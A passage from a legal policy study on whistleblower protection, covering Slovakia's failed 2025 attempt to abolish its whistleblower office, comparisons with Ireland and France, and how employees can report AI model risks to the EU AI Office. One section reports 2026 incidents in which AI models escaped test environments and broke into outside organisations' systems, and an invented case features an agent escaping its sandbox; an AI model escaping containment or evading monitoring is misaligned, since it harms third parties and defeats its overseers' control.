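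The next attempt was also fast-tracked. On 6 November 2025 coalition MPs proposed weaker protection for whistleblowers, and on 22 November the government approved a bill to abolish the office, according to a timeline in Whistleblowing International Network's *Slovakia U-Turns as EU Enforcement and Civil Society Prevail* (2026). TASR's *Parliament* (2025) reports that the bill came from the Interior Ministry. The office had fined that ministry in 2024 and was still in dispute with it over the suspended police officers.

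Slovak law allows the fast-track procedure only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to fundamental rights or a risk of serious economic damage to the state. Opposition MPs later described the process in a petition, which the Constitutional Court summarised in *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky, 2025). On 25 November the majority ended the debate at 23:04, with dozens of MPs still waiting to speak, and approved the fast track at 23:18. A parliamentary committee refused to hear the office's chair, Zuzana Dlugošová. On the evening of 8 December, coalition MPs introduced an amendment that substantially changed the bill, removing several provisions that Prosecutor General Maroš Žilinka had criticised. MPs had only hours to study the amendment.

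Parliament adopted the law on 9 December by 78 votes to 57, according to Arab News' *Slovak parliament passes law to abolish whistleblower protection office* (2025). President Peter Pellegrini vetoed it on 11 December and asked MPs to reject it entirely. They overrode the veto the next day without changing the text. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

### What the law would have changed

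A new Office for the Protection of Victims of Crime and Whistleblowers would have inherited the old office's rights and duties and taken over the compensation of crime victims from the Justice Ministry. On paper, it would have been an independent authority with nationwide powers, according to TASR's *House Passes Bill to Transform Whistleblowers Protection Office*.

The chair and vice-chair would have lost their posts on 1 January, although the law they were serving under gave them seven-year terms. The speaker of parliament would then have appointed an interim head to serve until parliament elected a new chair nominated by the government. Because the law set no deadline for that election, someone chosen by a single politician could have run the office for months or years. That person would have had access to whistleblowers' files and the power to decide whether the Interior Ministry could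 transfer the officers it was fighting in court.

The law would also have made protected status less secure. Prosecutors and administrative authorities would have had to keep checking whether a report still counted as "qualified", meaning useful in a case of serious wrongdoing, and whether the person had made it in good faith. They would have had to check both on their own initiative and when an employer sent them relevant information, and to cancel the protection if the report failed either test.

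Suppose a prosecutor protects an accountant because her report could help identify who rigged a contract. Two years later her employer asks for a review, and another prosecutor decides the report was never useful enough. She would lose her protection even though she had done nothing wrong and no new facts had emerged. The existing Act already lets authorities end protection for people who reported in bad faith, so the new risk fell mainly on honest whistleblowers. Arab News reported that critics estimated about 100 people could lose protection.

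### The government's reasons and the objections

In 2023 the government had argued that people, especially police officers, were overusing or abusing protected status. In 2025 it justified the fast track by saying that quick action would prevent further harm to the dignity of crime victims and whistleblowers. After the court suspended the law, the Interior Ministry called it sound and predicted that it would take effect, according to TASR's *Interior Ministry to Present Qualified Position on UOO Before Court*.

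Employers have little say when a prosecutor grants protected status, and an independent office might compensate crime victims better than a ministry does. But Parliament could have addressed both points by changing the rules on protection and giving the existing office the extra work, while letting the chair finish her term. The opposition MPs concluded that the law's main purpose was to remove her because her office's work had affected members of the government. The law's text alone can't prove that motive, but the government offered no better explanation for ending her term.

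The MPs also objected that the bill came with no analysis and no real cases showing that victims or whistleblowers needed urgent help. Žilinka agreed that there was no urgency and wrote that coalition MPs had not denied this in the debate. His criticism matters more because his own prosecutors would have carried out many of the reviews.

Other institutions worried about the effect on people who had already reported. In Verejný ochranca práv's *Odporúčam Ústavnému súdu SR pozastaviť účinnosť zákona o ochrane oznamovateľov* (2025), the Slovak Ombudsman, Róbert Dobrovodský, asked the court to suspend the law and warned of irreversible effects on whistleblowers' freedom of expression. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, wrote to the Commission on 28 November because it feared that the proposals would affect ongoing cases retroactively and weaken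 the protection of EU money, according to the European Parliament's *Rule of law, fundamental rights and misuse of EU funds in Slovakia* (2026).

### The Constitutional Court's suspension

Sixty-three opposition MPs petitioned the Constitutional Court on 10 December, the day after the first vote. On 17 December the court suspended the whole law. It found that letting the law take effect before deciding whether it was constitutional was too risky.

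The law also put at risk people who already had protection. They had applied under the earlier rules and could not reverse that decision. Because the law contained no transitional provisions, the Constitutional Court expected the new reviews to apply to them immediately. It reasoned that a state that encourages people to seek protection may suddenly change the terms of that protection only if an adequate public interest justifies it.

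The abolition of the office raised a different problem, because a clause that abolishes an institution has its full effect on the day it comes into force, and a later judgment may come too late to restore the institution. The court had faced this problem when the coalition replaced the public broadcaster's management. Those provisions took effect on the day the petition arrived, and the court declined to suspend them because suspension would not have brought the old management back.

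This time the MPs acted early enough. The court held that it could suspend a law that parliament had finally approved but the state had not yet published. It reasoned that if it let the law take effect and later struck it down, whistleblowers and employers would face three sets of rules in a short time. If it suspended the law and later upheld it, the rules would change only once, somewhat later than parliament wanted. The official collection of laws published the suspension, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky, 2025), on 23 December, nine days before the office was due to close.

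### The Commission and the €590 million

The European Commission opened an infringement case on 30 January 2026 and gave Slovakia until 2 March to reply. Commissioner Michael McGrath said the law breached EU rules on the office's independence, the conditions for protection, confidentiality and the right to an effective remedy, according to TASR's *McGrath*. An infringement case can end in the EU Court of Justice, but that often takes years.

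The government came under financial pressure much sooner. Slovakia had used the EU's recovery fund to set up the office, and the office says the country committed in return to keeping it functioning and independent. Early in 2026 the Commission approved the substance of Slovakia's sixth payment request, worth €590 million. The last formal step then stalled because of the changes to the office, according to STVR's *EU Delays Formal Approval of Slovakia's 6th Recovery Payment Over UOO Changes* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster. The Slovak government office in charge of the recovery plan said the Commission would wait for the Constitutional Court's ruling. The suspension therefore kept the whistleblower office open but also delayed the payment for as long as the case lasted.

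On 17 March parliament repealed the law through an amendment to the Criminal Code. Robert Puci, who leads the parliamentary group of the coalition party Hlas, said the reason was the EU's threat to refuse the payment and reclaim earlier ones. Tibor Gašpar, who had co-sponsored the late amendment in December, said the coalition was "being pragmatic". Peter Kmec, also of Hlas, admitted it had been a mistake not to discuss the amendments with the Commission, according to STVR's *Lawmakers Repealed Law Establishing Office that Was Intended to Replace UOO*. The opposition's Zuzana Mesterová asked what had become of the urgent threat that was supposed to justify the law.

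### Which safeguard did what

Without the court's suspension, the office would have closed on 1 January, four weeks before the Commission opened its case. The Commission could then have demanded a new independent office, but Dlugošová would already have left and an interim head would have had the files. The suspension prevented this but did not make the coalition give up. The Interior Ministry expected to win in court and could have waited for the ruling.

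The blocked payment made waiting expensive and, judging by the politicians' own explanations, almost certainly led to the repeal. The Directive's contribution is harder to measure. It gave the Commission legal grounds to object. It requires independent reporting channels, but does not protect any particular office or its head's term. No court decided whether the replacement office would have met the independence requirement.

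The Constitutional Court ended its case on 6 May because the disputed law no longer existed, as it explained in a second *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*. The Commission closed its own case on 8 July, saying the repeal had resolved its concerns, according to TASR's *EC* (2026). A future majority that wants to abolish the office would therefore face no judgment against doing so. It would also face less financial pressure, because the recovery fund is due to make its last payments by the end of 2026. Gašpar said in March that nobody was preparing a new bill, while Puci said the coalition had withdrawn this one "for now".

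### After the repeal

In June Dlugošová filed a criminal complaint alleging that someone had loosened the wheels of her car. The office said this could have killed her or other road users, according to HNonline's *Dlugošová podala trestné oznámenie. Predsedníčke Úradu na ochranu oznamovateľov mali uvoľniť kolesá* (2026). The complaint does not establish who loosened the wheels or whether the incident was connected to her work.

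In October, the interior minister called for the police officers to lose their protection, arguing that the case they were involved in had been closed and was "made up", according to STVR's *Interior Minister Criticized Over Call to Withdraw Police Officers Whistleblower Status*. The office answered that closing a case without proving a crime does not end protection. Under the repealed law, the ministry, as the officers' employer, could have asked for a review.

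### How Ireland and France anchor their offices

Ireland and France gave whistleblowing duties to the heads of existing institutions, which makes those duties harder to attack separately.

| | Slovakia | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Chair with a seven-year term | The serving Ombudsman | Défenseur des droits, for a single six-year term |
| Legal basis of the institution | Ordinary act | Ordinary act | Constitution |
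| Legal basis of its whistleblowing role | The same act | A separate ordinary act | Organic law |
| Budget and staff | Its own | Shared with the Ombudsman | Shared with the Défenseur's other work |

In Ireland, the Commissioner is also the Ombudsman, who handles the public's complaints about hospitals, councils and government departments. A government that wanted to remove the Commissioner would need both houses of parliament to vote to remove the Ombudsman, on grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity. This protects the person more than the role, because parliament could still give the Commissioner's duties to another body by ordinary law and leave the Ombudsman in place.

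The shared arrangement is also cheap, since an office that receives about 400 reports a year hardly needs its own finance and IT departments. But the Commissioner's work has to share one head's attention and one budget with other work. If the government cut the Ombudsman's funding, whistleblowers could wait longer without any change to the whistleblowing law.

France protects the institution most strongly. Article 71-1 of the constitution establishes the Défenseur des droits, so abolishing it would require a constitutional amendment. But the Défenseur's role regarding whistleblowers is not in the constitution. It comes from an organic law, a special type of law implementing the constitution, which Parliament could amend. The Conseil constitutionnel must review every organic law before it takes effect, so a French opposition would not have to file a petition in time, as the Slovak MPs had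 to.

The loss of attention to whistleblowers is easier to see in France, where they brought only about one in 180 of the complaints and requests for information that the Défenseur received in 2025. A head who has to choose between whistleblowers and children, patients or victims of discrimination may reasonably put whistleblowers second. A standalone office cannot neglect them in this way, because it has no other work.

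Legal anchoring does not fully explain why only the Slovak office came close to abolition. The Slovak office can also block a minister's decisions about staff, while the Irish Commissioner mostly forwards reports and the French Défenseur issues non-binding opinions. A state that wants an office with the Slovak office's powers should expect ministers to resent it, and should protect the office's existence and its head's term in the constitution if possible. Otherwise, the state could at least write into the founding act that a serving head completes the term under any successor body. Parliament could repeal that clause too, but it would have to say openly that it was removing the head.

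## Where a report about a general-purpose AI model goes under EU law

Under EU law, the European Commission, rather than any of the national offices described so far, supervises the companies that build general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for chatbots, coding agents and other products. Someone who works for one of these companies can report it directly to the Commission, which can demand access to the model and fine the company. If the company then dismisses that person, they have to seek help from a court or authority in their own country.

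### Who can act on a report

The amended AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the Office can request documents, access a model to evaluate it and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the provider to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

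The AI Office also supervises some finished products, which the Act calls AI systems. These include chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, a national authority normally checks the tool and the AI Office checks the model. An engineer who sees the tool reject qualified women may not know whether the tool or the model is at fault.

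Before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. It can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. National whistleblowing offices have far less technical knowledge, since the median authority in NEIWA's survey had only six people.

A report will not necessarily lead to a formal investigation. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the Office prefers to start with what it calls a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider. These talks may fix a problem faster than a fine would, but the whistleblower will probably see little result.

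### What a provider can do wrong

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and supply it to authorities and the companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The most advanced models count as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as examples. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

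An employee might report that the company left a dangerous result out of its risk assessment, never reported a serious incident, or protected the model so poorly that an outsider could steal it. An employee might also report that the company misled the AI Office. The company can be fined for answering a formal request inaccurately, so the employee would not need to prove that the model is unsafe.

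Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with these duties. A report about one of these models may therefore describe a real weakness but no current breach.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. The Office can ask anonymous senders questions through a secure inbox, something Belgium's and Germany's central offices could not do when they opened.

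| Step | Time the AI Office allows itself |
|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | 7 working days |
| Tell the whistleblower whether it is competent | 14 working days |
| Give feedback on follow-up | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

These deadlines resemble the Directive's, but the Directive places its duties on member states, not EU bodies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the AI Office's confidentiality standards as a voluntary commitment and the first of its kind by an EU-level body. Three designated staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it gives identifying information to third parties. The Initiative supports people inside AI companies and advised the Office on the channel, so its assessment is not independent, though it acknowledges that it can't verify how the safeguards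 work in practice.

The European Commission does not state on its page about the tool how many people have used it, how many reports fell within the Office's remit or whether any led to action. Even a yearly total of reports, broken down by subject, would help potential whistleblowers, who have no record to judge the Office by.

The Commission runs two other reporting channels, but neither accepts anonymous reports. One takes complaints about AI systems but not about breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The other is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and they must send a signed form. An academic who finds a serious flaw in a model but has no professional link to its provider therefore doesn't fit any of the three channels.

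The contents of an anonymous report may also reveal who made it. If only six people saw a test log and the AI Office asks about that log, the company will suspect all six. French nuclear inspectors disguise the source of a tip, and the AI Office could do the same by requesting the records of a whole series of tests, not only the one in the report.

Proceedings to fine a provider create a further risk that the whistleblower could be identified, because the provider has the right to defend itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on the provider's access to the file and the protection of confidential information. Whistleblowers should therefore tell the AI Office which details could identify them.

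### When protection began

An employee can report an AI Act infringement directly to the EU, without first going to a national authority, and still qualify for protection in their own country. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements. Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report breaches within its scope to EU institutions and bodies, on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority.

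Under the Act's original timetable, Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to WSGR Data Advisor's summary, the amendments did not change when enforcement against model providers starts, but the summary does not discuss Article 87. Anyone relying on that article should check its wording in the consolidated Act.

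The Commission's explanation of the start date leaves unclear whether the date refers to the report or to the breach. It said that protection would cover only reports about breaches of the AI Act "from 2 August 2026 onwards", as quoted in Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Pingen takes the date to refer to the report, which is more sensible. The duties on providers of newer models have applied since August 2025, and nothing in the purpose of Article 87 suggests that an employee who reports a July 2026 breach in September should go unprotected.

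People who reported before August 2026 are in a weaker position, but some are still protected. The Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, data protection and the security of networks and information systems, and many AI problems involve one of these areas. AIWI also argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. That view would help early whistleblowers, but the Commission evidently did not share it when it launched the tool.

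National law could cause a more lasting difficulty. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly throughout the EU, but the remedies for retaliation are in a directive, which works through national laws. Some of these laws, such as Poland's and Belgium's, protect reports only in listed fields. In a 2025 guide for AI whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch warned that some states might be slow to add the AI Act to their lists. An employer could then argue that a report about a model's risk assessment isn't protected. Article 87 should defeat that argument, since courts must apply a regulation even if national law doesn't repeat it, but a whistleblower who has just lost their salary would not want to bring the test case.

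### What Brussels cannot supply

The AI Office can keep a whistleblower's name secret, and that may be enough to prevent retaliation. But if the employer learns or guesses the name, the Office cannot suspend a dismissal, order reinstatement or award lost pay. It can punish a provider for breaking the AI Act, but a company that complied with the Act could still have dismissed someone unlawfully. National courts and authorities decide whether a dismissal was unlawful, and the Irish, French and Slovak examples show how widely they differ in speed and strength.

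Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection and to refer cases to Brussels where necessary. They wrote before the AI Office had a reporting tool, when it was unclear how the office would receive reports. Because Article 6(4) sets the same conditions for protection on both routes, the national route's remaining advantage is practical. A national office that already has the file can respond quickly when an employer retaliates, whereas a court or office that hears of the matter only after the dismissal must first learn the facts.

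Someone who reports anonymously to Brussels must also be able to prove later that they made the report, or the reversed burden of proof will not help them. They should therefore keep the confirmation of receipt and the login details for the secure inbox somewhere other than a work laptop, which the employer can take back on the day it dismisses them.

### A serious danger that breaks no rule

Suppose a safety tester finds that a model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company has not released the model and has no plans to, but hundreds of employees can use it for research, and managers reject the tester's request to restrict access. The danger may be serious, but it is unclear whether the company has broken the AI Act, which exempts much of the work providers do before release.

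In a state whose whistleblowing law covers only listed breaches, the tester would have to connect the danger to one of them. The Directive also covers likely future breaches, so if the company planned to release the model next month without fixing the problem, the tester could report an expected breach of the duty to reduce systemic risk. That argument is much weaker if the company has no release planned.

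Ireland, France and Slovakia define wrongdoing more broadly:

| | Can a danger count without a breach of law? | Limit in the tester's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, or the environment | Excludes matters the worker is employed to detect, unless the employer is also at fault |
| France | Yes, as a threat or harm to the public interest | Courts may hold that the tester was only doing their job |
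| Slovakia | Yes, if someone's conduct harms society | No prior-consent protection without a crime or serious administrative offence |

The French wording, "threat to the public interest", fits AI risks best because it can include a model that manipulates voters or evades its developers' monitoring. An Irish worker would have to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety or to the environment, or rely on another category of wrongdoing. In Slovakia, the tester could ask for a 30-day suspension of a dismissal but could not require the employer to seek the whistleblower office's consent before dismissing them.

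The limits on protection for people who report what they are paid to find matter more in AI than in most industries, because the employees most likely to discover that a model is dangerous are the safety testers and security engineers whose job is to look for such dangers. In Ireland, a tester's best argument for protection is that managers knew of the danger and refused to act, which involves the employer in the wrongdoing. In France, a tester is safer after going beyond their normal duties to report the matter, for example to a regulator. In both countries, a written record of the warning and the refusal would be valuable.

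The AI Office invites reports on matters that the Directive may not cover. It welcomes information about possible breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in the wording AIWI quotes. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also lists harmful practices alongside suspected infringements in its description of the Office's reporting tool. This broad invitation is useful because employees often see a danger before they know which rule applies. But Article 6(4) of the Directive protects reports to EU bodies only if they concern breaches within the Directive's scope, so a person who reports a genuine danger at the Office's invitation could find that the Directive does not protect them.

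Wider national law may not fill that gap, because it may protect a report of a lawful danger only if the person sends it to a recipient it recognises. Someone in the tester's position would be safer reporting to a competent national authority as well as to Brussels, even if that authority can do nothing about the model.

### Test incidents and the research exemption

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can cause harm before its provider releases it. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

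Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

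Any such investigation would have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers the exclusion very clear. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that saying an escaped agent has been "put into service" stretches the meaning of the text.

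Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public and quoted Scannell. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official answered, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

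The Act's text gives some support to both sides. Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong, which favours Scannell. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. That duty would mean little if the Act did not apply to anything before release. One way to reconcile the two articles is to exempt the test but still hold a company responsible for how it manages the risks of developing models it has already released. That would not clearly cover a new model, which may be the most likely to escape.

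Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, sometimes for months. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act covers such internal deployment, although testing before it arguably remains outside. Apollo Research, a safety lab, takes a similar view of Article 2(8) but acknowledges uncertainty about general-purpose models. The Act's opening provisions cover AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models they mention only placing on the market. A provider could therefore argue that a model used only by its own staff was never placed on the market.

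A company may itself have to report such an incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, members of the Scientific Panel have also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. If the reporting duty has gaps, employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator about some of these incidents.

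Those employees do not have to settle the legal dispute before they report, because a reasonable belief is enough for protection. Someone who reports an escape that harmed EU customers can cite the Commission's position, and a court would struggle to call their belief unreasonable, even if judges later accept Scannell's reading. Reporting a dangerous test that stayed within the company's systems is riskier, because the Commission does not intend to enforce the Act in such cases.

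An employee can also look for a second legal basis for the report. If an escaped model copied customers' personal data or entered a hospital's network, the incident may have broken EU rules on data protection or network security. The Directive covered these rules long before August 2026, and the AI Act's research exemption does not limit them. The report should therefore describe how the model escaped, what it reached and whom it affected.

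### Secrets, security and staff outside the EU

Almost everything inside an AI company could be a trade secret, including training methods, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A whistleblower may still report secret information if they have reasonable grounds to think that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach. The authority that receives the information may use it only as far as proper follow-up requires.

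An engineer who wants to show that managers ignored a failed test might need the test report, the date and the managers' reply, but would almost never need the model's weights. Copying the weights would be hard to justify as necessary and could create the security risk the engineer wants to report. The AI Office can demand access to the model itself, so the whistleblower can help most by telling it which model, test or document to ask for.

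National security sets a firmer limit on what can be reported. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive leaves the rules on classified information unchanged. If a provider sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to a defence ministry, it still has its ordinary duties for the public model. An employee could report poor security in that model, but should not attach a classified assessment of how the ministry uses it. The employee may be able to report the general parts of the problem without the secret ones, but should consult a lawyer before submitting anything.

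The AI Act covers a Californian company that sells its model in Europe. The company's Californian employees may use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive does not protect them from dismissal if they do. AIWI suggests that some may be protected under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if the company materially misled its shareholders, but they would have to use a separate procedure.

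Koivula and Koch consider a person covered if they work in the EU under a foreign contract, or outside it under a contract governed by the law of an EU state. Both readings are plausible, but a large AI company may employ someone through a subsidiary in one country, manage them from another and keep the evidence on servers in a third. Before reporting, that person should find out which company is their legal employer, which law governs their contract and which country's court could order the company to reinstate them.

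## Running one AI disclosure through the national models

The following case is invented. An engineer works at the European office of a company whose general-purpose AI model went on sale in the EU in early 2026 and counts as posing systemic risk. In September, during a test, an agent running on the model got out of its test environment and read files on a customer's server. The AI Office later formally asked the company for a list of security incidents involving the model, and the company left this one out. The engineer has seen the incident log and a draft of the company's answer from which a manager deleted the paragraph about the incident. Seven other people had access to both. The manager has begun asking who opened the log, and the engineer fears she will be dismissed.

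These facts avoid most of the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption because the suspected breach is the incomplete answer, and the Commission can fine a company for that even if the test itself broke no rule. The sections below place the same office in Dublin, Paris, Bratislava and Berlin in turn, and count days from her report.

### The national AI regulators

The AI Act required each member state to name a single point of contact and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. Ireland gave the work to existing sector regulators and created a coordinating body, the AI Office of Ireland (Lynch and Davis, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a 2026 briefing for the Irish parliament). The bill is now law (President of Ireland, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*). The first appointments came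 in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026), when Ireland had 15 competent authorities for AI, according to an Irish Times editorial (2026).

None of the 15 enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers, because the Commission does that. The Irish coordinating body has almost the same name as the Commission's AI Office, so a worker in Dublin could easily write to the wrong one.

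Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland had no prescribed person for AI. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026), dated 8 June, added three bodies and rewrote the entries of 11 others, but did not add a prescribed person for AI. One of the 11 was the railway regulator, which the government had named as an AI authority in March 2025. Its new entry covers six subjects, including cableways and dangerous goods, but not AI. The order predates the appointments to the AI Office of Ireland, so anyone reporting should check for a later order. An AI entry may take a long time to arrive, since one of the three bodies added in 2026 is a gambling regulator whose founding act dates from 2024.

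France's decree of October 2022 lists the data protection, consumer and cybersecurity authorities as recipients of disclosures, but no dedicated AI body. The Défenseur des droits wrote in 2026 that the regulatory framework had not changed. In September 2025 the French government proposed sharing AI supervision among existing authorities, with the consumer directorate as the contact point. If that plan holds, some of the authorities supervising AI will already be on the decree's list, but for other subjects.

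Slovakia's AI regulator, whichever body the government designates, cannot fine the provider of a general-purpose model, so its identity matters less in this case. Someone reporting a product instead, such as a recruitment tool, should start with the Commission's published list of each state's market surveillance authorities.

### Whether a national office may forward the report to Brussels

A national office that receives the engineer's report will probably want to send it to the AI Office, but the law does not clearly require this. Under Article 11(6) of the Directive, an authority must pass on a report it cannot deal with, but only to another "competent authority", which the Directive defines as a national body. Article 11(2)(f) requires authorities to send reports to EU bodies only where EU or national law provides for it.

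EU law requires national authorities to report some matters to EU bodies. For example, they must report suspected crimes against the EU budget to the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for whistleblowing offices. Its Article 88 lets market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers, but only where they need this for their own tasks.

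Irish law has the same gap. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), a consolidated text updated to October 2023, requires recipients to send a report to EU bodies if it concerns a "breach" and EU or Irish law provides for the transfer. The Act defines "breach" mainly through an annex of EU laws that predates the AI Act. The 2026 AI bill, as published in June, would have amended four laws, but not the 2014 Act.

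An office with no duty to forward a disclosure may still be allowed to. The main legal obstacle is confidentiality, because the office may not reveal the engineer's identity beyond its authorised staff without her explicit consent. If she consents in writing, a transfer seems defensible, although no court has confirmed this. Without her consent, the office could send a summary that omits her name, but the manager has only eight people to suspect and might still identify her.

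Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to make such referrals but did not say which rule would allow them. A simpler solution is for the authority to tell the engineer about the AI Office's tool and let her send the report herself, which requires no power to transfer her file. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page on the website of Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, describes the Commission's channels and links to them.

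### Dublin

The Protected Disclosures Commissioner would normally have until day 14 to choose a recipient. As no prescribed person covers AI, he might choose the AI Office of Ireland as an "other suitable person". If the agent read personal data, he could send that part of the disclosure to the data protection regulator. The AI Office of Ireland could object, with good reason, that model providers are outside its remit, and the search for another recipient could last until day 35.

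The Act does not say that a suitable person must be Irish, but it gives that person duties, such as acknowledging the report within seven days. An Irish statute probably cannot impose these duties on the European Commission, which the AI Office in Brussels is part of. He would more likely have to accept the report himself than send it to the AI Office.

Once he accepts a report, he can demand documents from anyone, summon people and send authorised officers into the company's premises. He can appoint outside specialists as officers, including someone who understands how companies test AI models. Anyone who obstructs him risks up to two years in prison. But he cannot punish the company for the incomplete answer, so even if he proved that a manager deleted the paragraph, he would still depend on Brussels to act on it. He also tends to work slowly on the reports he accepts.

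The deadline for feedback does not restart when a report moves between Irish bodies. It normally runs for three months from the first acknowledgement, so a recipient that gets the file on day 35 has about nine weeks left, unless the case is complex enough to justify six months.

Irish law suits the engineer's case well. It treats a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation as wrongdoing, wherever it happens and whichever country's law applies, so the incomplete answer counts even if the AI Act is not listed in the annex. The exclusion for problems that workers are employed to detect does not apply, because the employer itself left the incident out. Irish courts presume that a disclosure is protected until someone proves otherwise.

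She can also report directly to an EU body under section 7B if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the scope of the Directive. An employer could argue that the information falls outside that scope because the Irish Act defines the Directive by its text as amended in 2020. Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Directive to AI Act infringements, should defeat that argument.

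The Irish rules are also unclear about when a worker who has reported to an EU body can go public. A worker who first reported to an employer or Irish authority can do so if the recipient did not take appropriate action in time. The clause on earlier reports to EU bodies leaves out that condition. Read literally, it would let the engineer go to the press the day after she reports to an EU body, as long as she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. A court might read the missing condition into the clause, so she should not rely on the omission.

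No Irish authority could stop her dismissal. She could apply to the Circuit Court for interim relief, normally within 21 days, and the court could order that her salary continue until her claim is decided. The maximum compensation for unfair dismissal over a disclosure is 260 weeks' pay. It can fall by up to a quarter if getting the wrongdoing investigated was not her main motive.

### Paris

In Paris, the engineer could ask the Défenseur des droits where to report. French law recognises reports to competent EU bodies, so the Défenseur could name the AI Office. She would then write to the AI Office herself, and the Défenseur would have nothing to forward. The law sets no deadline for the Défenseur's answer.

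She could instead choose a listed authority, but none covers the whole case. The cybersecurity agency might be interested in the escape, and the data protection authority could question the company about any personal data the agent read. Neither can punish the company for its incomplete answer to the AI Office. An authority that lacked competence would have to pass the report to another French body, so two French bodies might read it before anyone in Brussels does.

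After reporting, she could apply for certification, which can take six months. She should ask the Défenseur not to consult her employer while the manager is still looking for whoever opened the log. If keeping such logs is part of her job, reporting to a regulator would also put her in a stronger position in a French court than warning her manager would.

If the company dismissed her, she could make an urgent application to a labour court, with the Défenseur's support, and ask for an advance on her legal costs. Only the court could annul the dismissal.

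### Bratislava

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office could advise her and receive her report, but it could not assess the company's answer to the AI Office.

Her employer would need the office's consent to dismiss her only if she had protected status. For an administrative offence, the authority that punishes the offence grants that status. The AI Act's fines are high enough for the breach to count as serious wrongdoing, but the Commission imposes them. The Slovak Act does not clearly let an EU institution grant a Slovak status, so unless a prosecutor found evidence of a serious crime, she might have no authority to apply to for that status.

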